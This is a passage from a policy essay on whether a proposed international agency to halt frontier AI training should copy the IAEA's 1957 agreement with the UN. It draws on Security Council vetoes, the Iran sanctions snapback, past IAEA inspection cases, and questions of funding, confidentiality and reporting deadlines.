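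Governments have used the procedure against permanent members, with mixed results. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions calling on Israel to withdraw from Egypt, and then attacked Egypt themselves. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, which demanded a ceasefire. Britain and France had withdrawn their troops by the end of the year. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to bring about the withdrawal than the Assembly's vote, although the vote made the pressure easier to justify. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5, that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept fighting.

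Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of every veto. The permanent member has to explain its veto, but the veto stands. The debate on 1 October 2026 concerned the Russian and Chinese veto that ended the mandate of the experts monitoring the Iran sanctions. China's representative blamed the dispute on the United States leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and bombing Iran. The Assembly's president conceded that such debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

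### How the snapback reversed the veto

A more promising idea comes from Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. The United States and its European allies feared that if they lifted the UN sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, usually called the snapback, that would bring the sanctions back if the Council did nothing.

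Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions resolutions automatically applied again. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, because a veto could only block the resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Any of the other three permanent members could ensure the sanctions returned by vetoing that resolution.

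The United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025 that Iran was breaking its commitments. On 19 September the Council's president, South Korea, put forward a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It received four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the sanctions relief by six months. That also got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*,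 2025). The thirty days from the notice ran out on the evening of 27 September in New York (midnight GMT), and six sanctions resolutions came back into force.

The mechanism worked as its designers intended. The Council restored severe sanctions on Iran against the wishes of two permanent members, and nobody had to cast a veto.

### What Russia and China could still block

Russia and China did not accept the result. Before the deadline, Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as RFE/RL (2025) reported. The two governments argue that the Europeans had no standing to start the procedure and did not follow it properly. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled after ten years, on 18 October 2025, and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it. The European reading fits the resolution better,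 because the three countries were still participants and the expiry date applied only if nobody had restored the sanctions first. But no court has ruled on this, and the Council cannot settle it while its permanent members disagree.

The disagreement has crippled enforcement. A committee of all Council members oversees the sanctions and decides by consensus, so Russia and China could stop its work without a formal veto. In April 2026 they apparently opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the panel of experts, according to Security Council Report. The committee had no chair, and the quarrel also kept the Council from appointing chairs for its other committees. By August that deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month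 deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

The veto of 17 September 2026 ended a panel that had no approved members. The Secretary-General had proposed some, but the Council never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Two weeks later, Britain insisted that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State", as *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports. Governments that agree with Britain can enforce the sanctions, and banks and shipping companies in those countries have to comply. Russia and China can continue trading with Iran and maintain that they are breaking no law.

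A halt treaty could come with a similar procedure. The Council would adopt sanctions in advance, suspend them for every country, and let a report from the halt agency end the suspension unless the Council voted to continue it. The Council could also shorten the thirty days to three. But the United States and China would have to give up the veto that protects them. In 2015 the permanent members gave up only the ability to protect Iran with a veto, and only for ten years. When the United States proposed a permanent arrangement in 1946 that would have covered the Soviet Union itself, the Soviet Union refused.

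The Iranian case also suggests that a snapback should restore the monitoring of sanctions as well as the sanctions themselves. Resolution 2231 brought back a committee and a panel, but the Council still had to appoint their members. If the agency's own staff monitored the sanctions on AI chips, a permanent member could not keep the monitoring posts empty.

### The end of the North Korea panel

The best evidence of how a permanent member treats an inquiry into its own conduct comes from the sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Security Council on how countries were carrying out those sanctions. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

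By then the panel had been investigating Russia. Its last report, more than 600 pages long, confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), from a commentator's newsletter. The American envoy made a similar charge about Iran after the September 2026 veto, saying that the experts "would have shined the light" on prohibited co-operation between Iran and its partners. The accusation comes from a rival, but VOA, the American government's broadcaster, gave specifics, citing Russian purchases of Iranian missiles and a delivery of attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026.

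Russia had wanted the Council to set an expiry date for the North Korea sanctions, but they have none, and Russia could not end them because the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. The veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place. The monitors' mandate, however, had to be renewed every year, so Russia could end it by vetoing the renewal.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team outside the UN to replace the panel. France and the United States have considered something similar for Iran. Massoud reported on 1 October 2026 that the United States was seeking a new multilateral body (*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Russia cannot veto such a team, but it can dismiss the team's reports as the work of its opponents more easily than those of a UN panel.

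### Could any institution coerce a great power?

Defenders of a UN tie can fairly question whether an agency outside the UN would handle the American cluster any differently. Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the Executive Council could find the United States in violation and require it to give up AI hardware. If the United States refused, the other members could deny it chips, impose sanctions or risk a war. They would have the same choices after a Security Council veto, because a failed resolution would not prohibit any of them. Under MIRI's later proposal for a council of two, the United States could block even the finding of a violation.

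On this view, the veto reflects a limit that would exist without it. The veto may even be useful, because a Council that could outvote the United States or China might order its members into a conflict with a nuclear power, and they would have to fight or disobey. Dean Acheson made much the same argument about the Baruch Plan, and it seems right for the two leading AI powers. Each one's likely response would restrain the other, and moving the agency out of the UN would not strengthen that response.

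The argument is much weaker for the other permanent members. France and the United Kingdom depend on imported AI chips, and the United States and China could together stop a French or British training run by cutting off supplies and services. The Suez crisis of 1956 showed that a stronger country can coerce a permanent member. Yet France could veto a resolution that made such an embargo binding on every state, even if the other fourteen members supported it. The list of countries with vetoes dates from 1945 and is a poor guide to which countries could resist pressure over AI.

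The argument that the veto prevents a world war also doesn't explain why it should protect allies. Syria was not a great power in 2011, and the Council could have ordered it to co-operate with the IAEA without risking such a war, but Russia and China opposed even reporting Syria to the Council. A halt agency would face the same difficulty if a permanent member let a friendly country host a cluster that the member could not openly build at home.

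The 2024 veto removed people whose job was to collect evidence, and the 2026 veto ended any chance of appointing such people for Iran. Neither veto stopped anyone from coercing Russia or China. If the United States and China are to restrain each other, each needs reliable and early evidence of what the other is doing. A halt agency whose inspectors needed the Security Council to renew their mandate could lose the means of providing that evidence.

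How much damage a veto does depends heavily on whether the treaty makes other governments wait for the Security Council. The 1957 agreement does not, and MIRI's drafts let a party skip the appeal to the Council in an emergency. Export bans need no Council approval, but most military strikes on a data centre would. A veto therefore does little to hinder a coalition that can rely on chip and trade restrictions, but it is a serious obstacle if the coalition believes it has to use force.

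The permanent members could reduce this problem by promising in the halt treaty not to use the veto when the agency reported a violation. France has urged them since 2013 not to use it in cases of mass atrocity, and France and Britain have signed a code of conduct to that effect, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A veto that broke the promise would still be valid in the Council, but it would be a separate, public violation of the halt treaty, and the other parties could respond to it without waiting for further proof about the training run.

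## Whether autonomy protects the agency's findings

The United States and China can restrain each other only if each believes what the inspectors report, even when they clear the other side. Supporters of the 1957 model hope that both countries would believe an agency that no government controls. At the IAEA, the inspectors and Directors General, who report the facts, have a much better record of independence than the Board of Governors, whose member states vote on what those facts mean.

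### Iraq in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing for war. American officials argued that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme, citing its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger. On 27 January 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had so far found no evidence of a revived programme and needed a few more months to be sure, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). He repeated this on 14 February, adding that some questions were still open (UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003)).

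ElBaradei's 7 March statement for the IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, addressed the claims in detail, drawing on 218 inspections at 141 sites. Iraq had handed over designs, purchase records and minutes of meetings for a rocket that used the tubes, and these explained why it had kept changing the specifications. The agency's centrifuge experts thought Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment. Several governments had supplied documents about the alleged uranium deal with Niger. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were "not authentic". ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme.

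Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, replied at the same meeting that in 1991 the agency had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and had then discovered one (United Nations (2003)). Nine days later, Vice-President Dick Cheney told NBC News, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong" (NBC News (2003)). The inspectors left on 17 March, and the invasion began within days.

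ElBaradei, the head of the agency, had contradicted its most powerful member on the eve of a war, and he was right. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended his nuclear programme in 1991, and found no evidence of concerted efforts to restart it (Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*).

It is less clear that the agency's autonomy let ElBaradei report his findings freely. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, which the Security Council created and controlled. On 7 March he reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of the mobile biological weapons units that intelligence agencies had described, and so far no underground weapons factories. He was more guarded than ElBaradei, because many questions about Iraq's old chemical and biological stocks remained open. But he too evidently felt free to report facts that Washington did not want to hear.

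A halt agency would face the American objection too. Powell and Cheney could make it without showing that ElBaradei was biased, because his agency had been fooled before. According to the Iraq Survey Group, several thousand people were working on Iraq's nuclear programme when it ended in 1991. Autonomy may help keep inspectors honest, but it does not make them better at detecting violations. A rival will accept an all-clear only from inspectors who would probably have caught a violation, and a new halt agency would have no track record to show that its inspectors could.

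### South Korea and Egypt

In November 1997 the agency found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. The agency raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea admitted to separating plutonium only in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first. South Korea also refused the agency's requests in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser research centre. In August 2004 it disclosed that scientists there had used lasers to enrich uranium.

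ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) that the laser experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to an average of about 10 per cent and a peak of 77 per cent. South Korea had also made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal without reporting it. He listed a series of failures to report between 1982 and 2000. The government maintained that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's news report *IAEA*, a diplomat in Vienna doubted this because 14 government scientists had taken part, their equipment was expensive and South Korea had deceived the agency before.

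On 25 November, South Korea urged the agency not to report it to the Security Council (Dawn, *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council*, 2004). The next day the Board closed its discussion with a statement by its chair (IAEA, 2004). The statement called the failures a matter of "serious concern" but did not mention non-compliance or the Security Council. It noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was co-operating and had an Additional Protocol in force.

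These are reasonable grounds for leniency, since 200 milligrams is far too little for a bomb. Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compares South Korea's case with Iran's, which the agency considered the same week. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms of natural uranium in similar ones. The comparison is fair for the experiments, but Iran was also building a large enrichment plant, and the Board had not yet reported Iran to the Security Council either.

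Romania's case is closer to South Korea's. Its secret plutonium experiment was also small and in the past, yet the Board passed the case to the Security Council "for information". The Board could have used the same mild form for South Korea, as it had for Libya eight months earlier.

Egypt's case followed in early 2005, when ElBaradei reported his own country to the Board for "repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities", according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Board did not refer Egypt to the Council. Egypt had not ratified an Additional Protocol, so the Board could not have cited one in Egypt's favour.

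The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts South Korea and Egypt among eight cases of non-compliance. In both cases, the Director General described the breaches in detail, but the Board declined to call them non-compliance. Placing a halt agency outside the UN would not prevent such leniency, because it came from the IAEA's own member states before the UN had any say.

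### Iran's charges of bias

In June 2025, during the Israeli bombing, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that the statement came too late. He accused Grossi of writing a biased report that other governments had used to obtain the Board's finding of non-compliance and Israel had then used as a pretext for war. When Iran put its suspension of co-operation into law in July, it cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

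Iran was still making the same case in November 2026. The spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused the agency of one-sided reports and complained that it would not name "military aggression" as the main reason inspections had stopped. Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran also told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear facilities, but promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

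By then the agency had lost track of a great deal in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it for almost a year and a half. They had been due to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. The Associated Press reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

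The facts give little support to the charge of bias, since Grossi's statement about the lack of proof hardly helped the governments that were bombing Iran. Iran's complaint about the strikes is harder to answer. Condemning them would have meant taking a political position against two members of the agency, but not condemning them made Grossi look partisan to Iran. The head of a halt agency would face the same choice if a government bombed a data centre after reading the inspectors' reports.

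Iran has also long objected that the agency relies on intelligence from Iran's enemies. Punsiri's master's study of Iraq, South Korea and Iran, *IAEA Safeguards Role in International Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2019), cites Iran's claim that the agency based its requests to visit certain sites on fake Israeli material. She concludes that whether governments accept the agency's findings depends heavily on the inspected state's relations with the major powers in the Security Council. She blames this on the agency's duty to report to the Council and the General Assembly.

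Her conclusion fits all three countries, but the reporting duty probably explains little of what happened. The United States rejected the Iraq findings because they conflicted with its own intelligence, and South Korea's case never reached the Council. The IAEA's public rejection of the forged Niger documents suggests a better way to ease suspicions about intelligence. A halt agency would need tips from American and Chinese spies to find hidden clusters, and each side would have more reason to trust how the agency used the other's tips if it had publicly rejected forged evidence before.

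### Who pays for the inspectors

Under the UN's scale of contributions for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. The IAEA's scale is similar, so roughly two-fifths of its regular budget comes from the two governments that a halt would most need to restrain.

Under Article XIX of the Statute, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the total it owed for the previous two years. A government can therefore stop paying for more than a year without formal penalty, while the agency still has to pay salaries every month. The 1957 agreement does not require the UN to cover the shortfall.

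The United States used this leverage in 1982. That September, a year after Israel bombed Iraq's research reactor, the General Conference narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and withheld money. It returned early in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The episode shows that a political vote in one part of the agency can put the inspectors' funding at risk despite the agency's autonomy. It does not show that a large contributor can buy a safeguards finding, because the dispute was not about one.

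Slower pressure, applied through the budget, may do more harm. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the main contributors kept the IAEA's regular budget roughly flat after inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards kept growing. An agency that cannot afford enough inspectors can miss violations even if nobody alters its reports. Voluntary contributions, which paid for part of the monitoring of the 2015 Iran deal, carry a different risk, because a donor can choose which investigations to fund and the agency may come to depend on that donor.

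A halt agency could be more vulnerable to withheld funding than the IAEA. If the United States and China split the regular budget equally under MIRI's November 2025 agreement, either could halve it by withholding its share. The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would spread the cost more widely, so a country that withheld its share would do less damage, though the largest economies would still pay the most.

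### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Iran raised another worry in November 2026, when it asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused the agency's information. The Associated Press reported that the request came shortly after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. A government that expects inspectors to pass its secrets to a rival has a reason to refuse them entry even if it is obeying the rules.

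The 1957 agreement lets the agency withhold its members' confidential information from most of the UN, but not from the Security Council. Even the International Court of Justice has a weaker claim than the Council, because Article X, in the text the IAEA published, lets the agency make its own arrangements to protect confidential information that the Court requests. How much the Council exception would matter to a halt agency depends on what its inspectors had seen.

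Records of chip workloads, such as power use, network traffic and the length of each job, are fairly easy to handle. They might reveal a company's customers or how busy its cluster is, but the agency could usually give the Council a summary instead. The number of chips, the length of a training run and the total computation could show that the run had exceeded the training threshold without revealing anything useful about the model.

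Model weights are far more sensitive than the plans of an enrichment plant. They are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. A country with the plans must still be able to build the plant, which takes years, while stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

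If the agency held a copy of an illegal model's weights and the Council requested it under Article IX, fifteen governments could receive a model the treaty was meant to prevent. The agency could argue that the Council did not need the weights to keep the peace, but the agreement does not say who would decide. It would be safer for the agency never to hold a copy. Inspectors could examine the weights where they were stored and take away only test results and a digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the weights.

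Military computing is the hardest case. An inspector would have to confirm that a cluster used for codebreaking, for example, was not also training a banned model, while learning as little as possible about the codebreaking. The IAEA, the United States and Russia faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on equipment for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing anything about the weapons' design. An "information barrier" kept the measurements inside the device, which showed only whether the material met agreed criteria. They never put the system into routine use. A similar device in a data centre might show only whether a cluster had passed the training threshold, but both sides would have to be confident that nobody had tampered with it.

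The Council's right to information would expose some countries more than others. A formal request would probably be a substantive decision, so the United States or China could veto a request about its own military computers. India and Japan, which have no veto, would have good reason to demand a narrower version of Article IX before letting inspectors into a defence ministry's data centre.

Leaks by member states may be a bigger danger than requests from the Council. The agency sent its members a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press published details the same day. A halt agency's board would have at least as many governments with contacts in the press.

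Secrecy also makes findings easier to dismiss, because nobody can check them. ElBaradei could describe the aluminium tubes and the forged documents in public, so outsiders could judge his reasoning. If a halt agency accused China of illegal training and could publish only that a sealed device had shown a red light, China could easily deny it. The agency's members could agree in advance that it would always publish a few facts about a violation, such as the location, the number of chips, the dates and the total computation. These facts would support an accusation without helping anyone build a model.

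### Where the protection came from

The 1957 agreement gave ElBaradei a way to address the Security Council, but it did little to protect him from governments that disliked what he told the Council. By recognizing the agency's autonomy, the UN accepted that the General Assembly and the Secretariat would not run it. The ban on taking instructions from governments and the rules for appointing the Director General are in the agency's Statute.

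The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but the appointment rules gave it no veto on the Board, and it found too little support to block him. In June 2005 it joined a consensus to reappoint him.

The OPCW was also autonomous and also had an agreement with the UN, but its member states removed its first head, José Bustani, in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States had accused him of mismanagement, while he said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. ElBaradei kept his post largely because more governments supported him, and a treaty cannot guarantee that support.

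A close tie to the UN can create a conflict of interest. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General while he was still running the IAEA. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so he had a personal reason not to offend any of the five. This gave Iran, which has no veto, another reason for suspicion, though it does not show that he slanted a report. A halt treaty could bar the head of the halt agency from seeking a senior UN post for several years after leaving office.

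None of these rules protects the Board's judgement, because its members are governments and vote according to their interests. Findlay wants the Board to take full responsibility for deciding what counts as non-compliance, and the agency and its members to be more open about compliance. For a halt agency, openness would probably do more good than another clause on autonomy. ElBaradei's report on South Korea remained "for official use only" until the Board released it on the day it closed the case. If the head of a halt agency could publish the basic facts before the board voted, other governments could act on them even if a majority of the board declined to call them a violation.

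## Which clauses a halt agency could keep and which it would have to change

A halt agency could copy most of the 1957 agreement almost word for word, but it would have to rewrite the clauses that matter after a state has cheated. None of the leading proposals for a halt includes a draft agreement with the UN, so the adaptation below is original analysis.

Three younger organizations have made their own agreements with the UN, which settle several of the same points differently from the IAEA's. The OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons, signed in October 2000, and the text is in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). The commission preparing an organization to monitor the nuclear test ban had signed five months earlier (UN General Assembly, *Agreement to regulate the relationship between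 the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission*, 2000). The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, signed its agreement in 2004.

| 1957 clause | What it would do for a halt agency | Keep or change | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy under the UN's aegis (Article I) | Let it run its own inspections with the UN's recognition | Keep, but drop the duty to conform with UN disarmament policies | Nobody has defined who makes those policies |
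| Confidentiality and Council requests (Articles II and IX) | Oblige it to give the Security Council whatever peace requires | Change | The Council could ask for model weights |
| Yearly reports and notices to the Council (Article III) | Give it a direct line to the Council before any formal finding | Keep, and name the Director General as the sender | A board could otherwise sit on the notice |
| Reports of non-compliance (Article III) | Bring violations before the Council and the Assembly | Change | The clause has no deadline and depends on a vote |
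| Considering UN resolutions (Article V) | Make it discuss the UN's views without obeying them | Keep | It costs little and reassures states without a board seat |
| Agenda items (Article VIII) | Let each side raise matters with the other | Keep | It gives the agency another way to reach the Council |
| Advisory opinions (Article X) | Let it put legal questions to the International Court of Justice | Keep | A general authorization saves a vote on each question |
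| Budget sent to the Assembly (Article XVI) | Invite comments on administrative spending | Drop | The OPCW does without it |
| Staff terms and travel papers (Articles XVIII and XIX) | Help it recruit and move inspectors | Keep | Building these services from nothing would take time |
| Amendment by both assemblies (Article XXIII) | Make the agreement slow to change | Keep, but leave all technical limits out of the text | Training thresholds may need revising within months |
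| Entry into force on approval (Article XXIV) | Delay the tie until both assemblies have met | Change | The two sides could apply the text from signature |
| No clause on the Council's reply | Leave the agency waiting | Add one | Members need to know when they may act without the Council |

### What the later agreements do differently

The OPCW promises "due regard" to UN disarmament policies, while the IAEA promises to act "in conformity with" them. A halt agency should choose the OPCW's weaker wording. The General Assembly might adopt a policy of spreading advanced AI to poorer countries, and the agency should not have to make its inspections conform to that policy.

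The OPCW's duty to report violations is narrower than the IAEA's. Its Executive Council takes cases "of particular gravity and urgency" to the General Assembly and the Security Council without first asking the conference of all member states, though the report still goes through the UN Secretary-General. This threshold would spare the Security Council complaints about late paperwork, but it would also let a reluctant board admit a breach and avoid reporting it by denying that it is grave. A halt agency could apply the threshold to minor breaches and require a report whenever a training run violated the ban.

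The test-ban commission and the Criminal Court can each choose whether to send reports to the UN, and the commission's agreement has no clause on violations. Neither agreement would give a halt agency the reporting duty it needs.

The OPCW's agreement is better than the IAEA's for dealing with states outside the treaty. It requires the OPCW to put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal, on request, when somebody may have used chemical weapons in a country that has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors joined the UN team that investigated the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, before Syria became a party to the convention. The Secretary-General could send that team without a Security Council vote, though he needed Syria's consent. A similar clause would let a halt agency's experts examine a suspected cluster in a non-member country that wanted to clear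 its name, and no permanent member could stop them.

The Security Council has two powers over the International Criminal Court that it lacks over the IAEA. It can refer a situation to the prosecutor, even in a country that never joined the Court, and it can ask the Court to defer an investigation or prosecution. Under the Court's founding treaty, a deferral lasts twelve months and the Council can renew it.

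A referral power would suit a halt agency well, because the Council could send it, with a clear mandate, into a country outside the treaty. Deferral is riskier, but it takes a Council resolution, so neither the United States nor China could use it to protect itself unless the other let the resolution pass. The two governments might want a deferral while they negotiate their way out of a crisis. The agreement could let the Council defer penalties for a few days at a time, but never inspections, because a training run would continue while the inspectors waited.

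A halt agency would be worse off with the OPCW clause that lets the Director-General brief the Security Council only "as duly mandated by the Executive Council". The 1957 agreement imposes no such condition on the head of the IAEA. With such a clause, Mohamed ElBaradei might have needed permission from a board that included the United States before telling the Security Council in 2003 that the Niger documents were forgeries.

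The OPCW must also submit each question for the International Court of Justice to the General Assembly. Wadsworth suggested the same procedure for the IAEA in 1957, but the IAEA's general authorization is more convenient. The UN promised the test-ban commission that it would protect any confidential information the commission gave it, a promise the IAEA never got. A halt agency should ask for the same promise and still keep model weights from the Council.

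### Deadlines

The 1957 agreement sets no deadline for reporting a violation, and the IAEA's Board once let fifteen months pass between a finding and a report. The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets deadlines for most of the steps that come before a report. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the agency calls a short-notice inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

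These time limits are short by the standards of arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has ten days to clarify a suspicion. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, and the verification annex then allows it up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

These deadlines are still slow compared with a training run. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could break the ban in about three days, two days before its government would have to explain anything. The book treaty lets a party request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, and any real treaty should keep that right.

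The draft sets no deadline for decisions made by governments, so the Executive Council may take as long as it likes to vote on an inspection or to judge whether a violation occurred. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which helps, but the treaty would need to forbid a state from removing names after an inspection has been called.

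Twenty-four hours' notice may also give an operator time to remove the evidence. Uranium leaves lasting traces, and IAEA inspectors found particles of it at a site in the Syrian desert nine months after Israel had bombed it. But an operator can delete a cluster's logs in minutes and send a model abroad over a cable, which guards searching cars at the gate would not detect. The inspection notice should therefore also serve as a preservation order, requiring the host to stop the job, save the records and disconnect the cluster from outside networks on receipt.

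The agreement with the UN would need only a few deadlines. The Director General could have 24 hours to notify the Security Council of a technical finding, and the agency's board could have 72 hours to vote on whether the state was in non-compliance. The Secretary-General would circulate the papers at once. The International Criminal Court's agreement with the UN already requires him to pass on the Council's referrals "immediately". These figures are guesses, but they are short enough to make a difference when a training run takes days.

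Short inspection deadlines are no use if nobody requests an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons, without first requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why the Americans did not send inspectors if they knew enough about the facilities to hit them. Governments may fear exposing their sources, or doubt that inspectors will find anything in time. The book treaty partly allows for this, because its Executive Council can also propose an inspection based on the agency's own analysis.

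### Automatic reports and false alarms

The IAEA reports a case to the Security Council as non-compliance only after its Board decides to send it. A halt agency could instead send technical findings to the Council automatically. That would remove the stage at which the IAEA's Board has spared friendly states and postponed awkward cases, but also the last chance to catch a mistake.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party demand a challenge inspection, and preparations begin as soon as the request is in order. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

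A halt treaty could apply the same rule to referrals. The Director General's finding would go to the Security Council after 24 hours unless three-quarters of the board voted to hold it back. On a board of 35, like the IAEA's, blocking a referral would take 27 votes. None of the IAEA's past referrals drew more than six votes against, so the accused state's supporters could not have blocked any of them. The board could still have held back a referral of South Korea in 2004, when no side much wanted one.

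The rule should cover only facts that inspectors can measure, such as a training run above the limit, an unregistered cluster larger than 16 H100s, or a refusal to open a site within 24 hours. Whether a researcher's new method counts as banned research is a matter of judgement, so a board of governments can vote on it.

Even tests of measurable facts produce false alarms. Suppose the agency watches 1,000 clusters and tests each one weekly, or 52,000 tests a year. If the test wrongly flags an innocent cluster once in every 10,000 tests, it will raise about five false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation a year and the test catches it, five out of six reports to the Security Council will be wrong, and governments will soon learn to ignore the reports.

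A second check would make false reports to the Council much rarer. If it wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred, and its errors were independent of the first test's, a false report would reach the Council about once in twenty years. One suitable method from the book treaty is for the agency to rerun the work that the operator declared and compare the results. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an unusual but legal job might cause both tests to err in the same way.

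The 1957 agreement already separates notices to the Council from reports of non-compliance, and a halt agency could use both. It could make the notice automatic and limit it to the measurements, the time, the place and any reply from the state. It would send the formal report after the second check, unless the board stopped it. A false alarm would then embarrass a government for a few days without anyone having accused it of breaking the treaty.

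The 1957 agreement does not specify which organ of the IAEA sends reports of non-compliance. A halt agency's agreement should assign this task to the Director General. The drawback is that governments would take far more interest in who held the job, and in removing a Director General they disliked, as the OPCW's member states removed José Bustani. A rule against dismissing the Director General while a report was pending would give some protection.

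A halt agency would also need to discourage states from abusing their right to request inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a state that did so should pay part of the inspection's cost. That would hardly deter the United States or China, but a one-year ban on requesting inspections might.

### Where to put the training threshold

Negotiators approved nearly all of the agreement's text on 24 June 1957, and it came into force 143 days later, after the UN General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference had both approved it. Amendments need the same two approvals. If a halt agency's agreement contained the training threshold, each change to the threshold could take about as long, even if nobody disagreed about the new number.

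The threshold has to keep falling as algorithms improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

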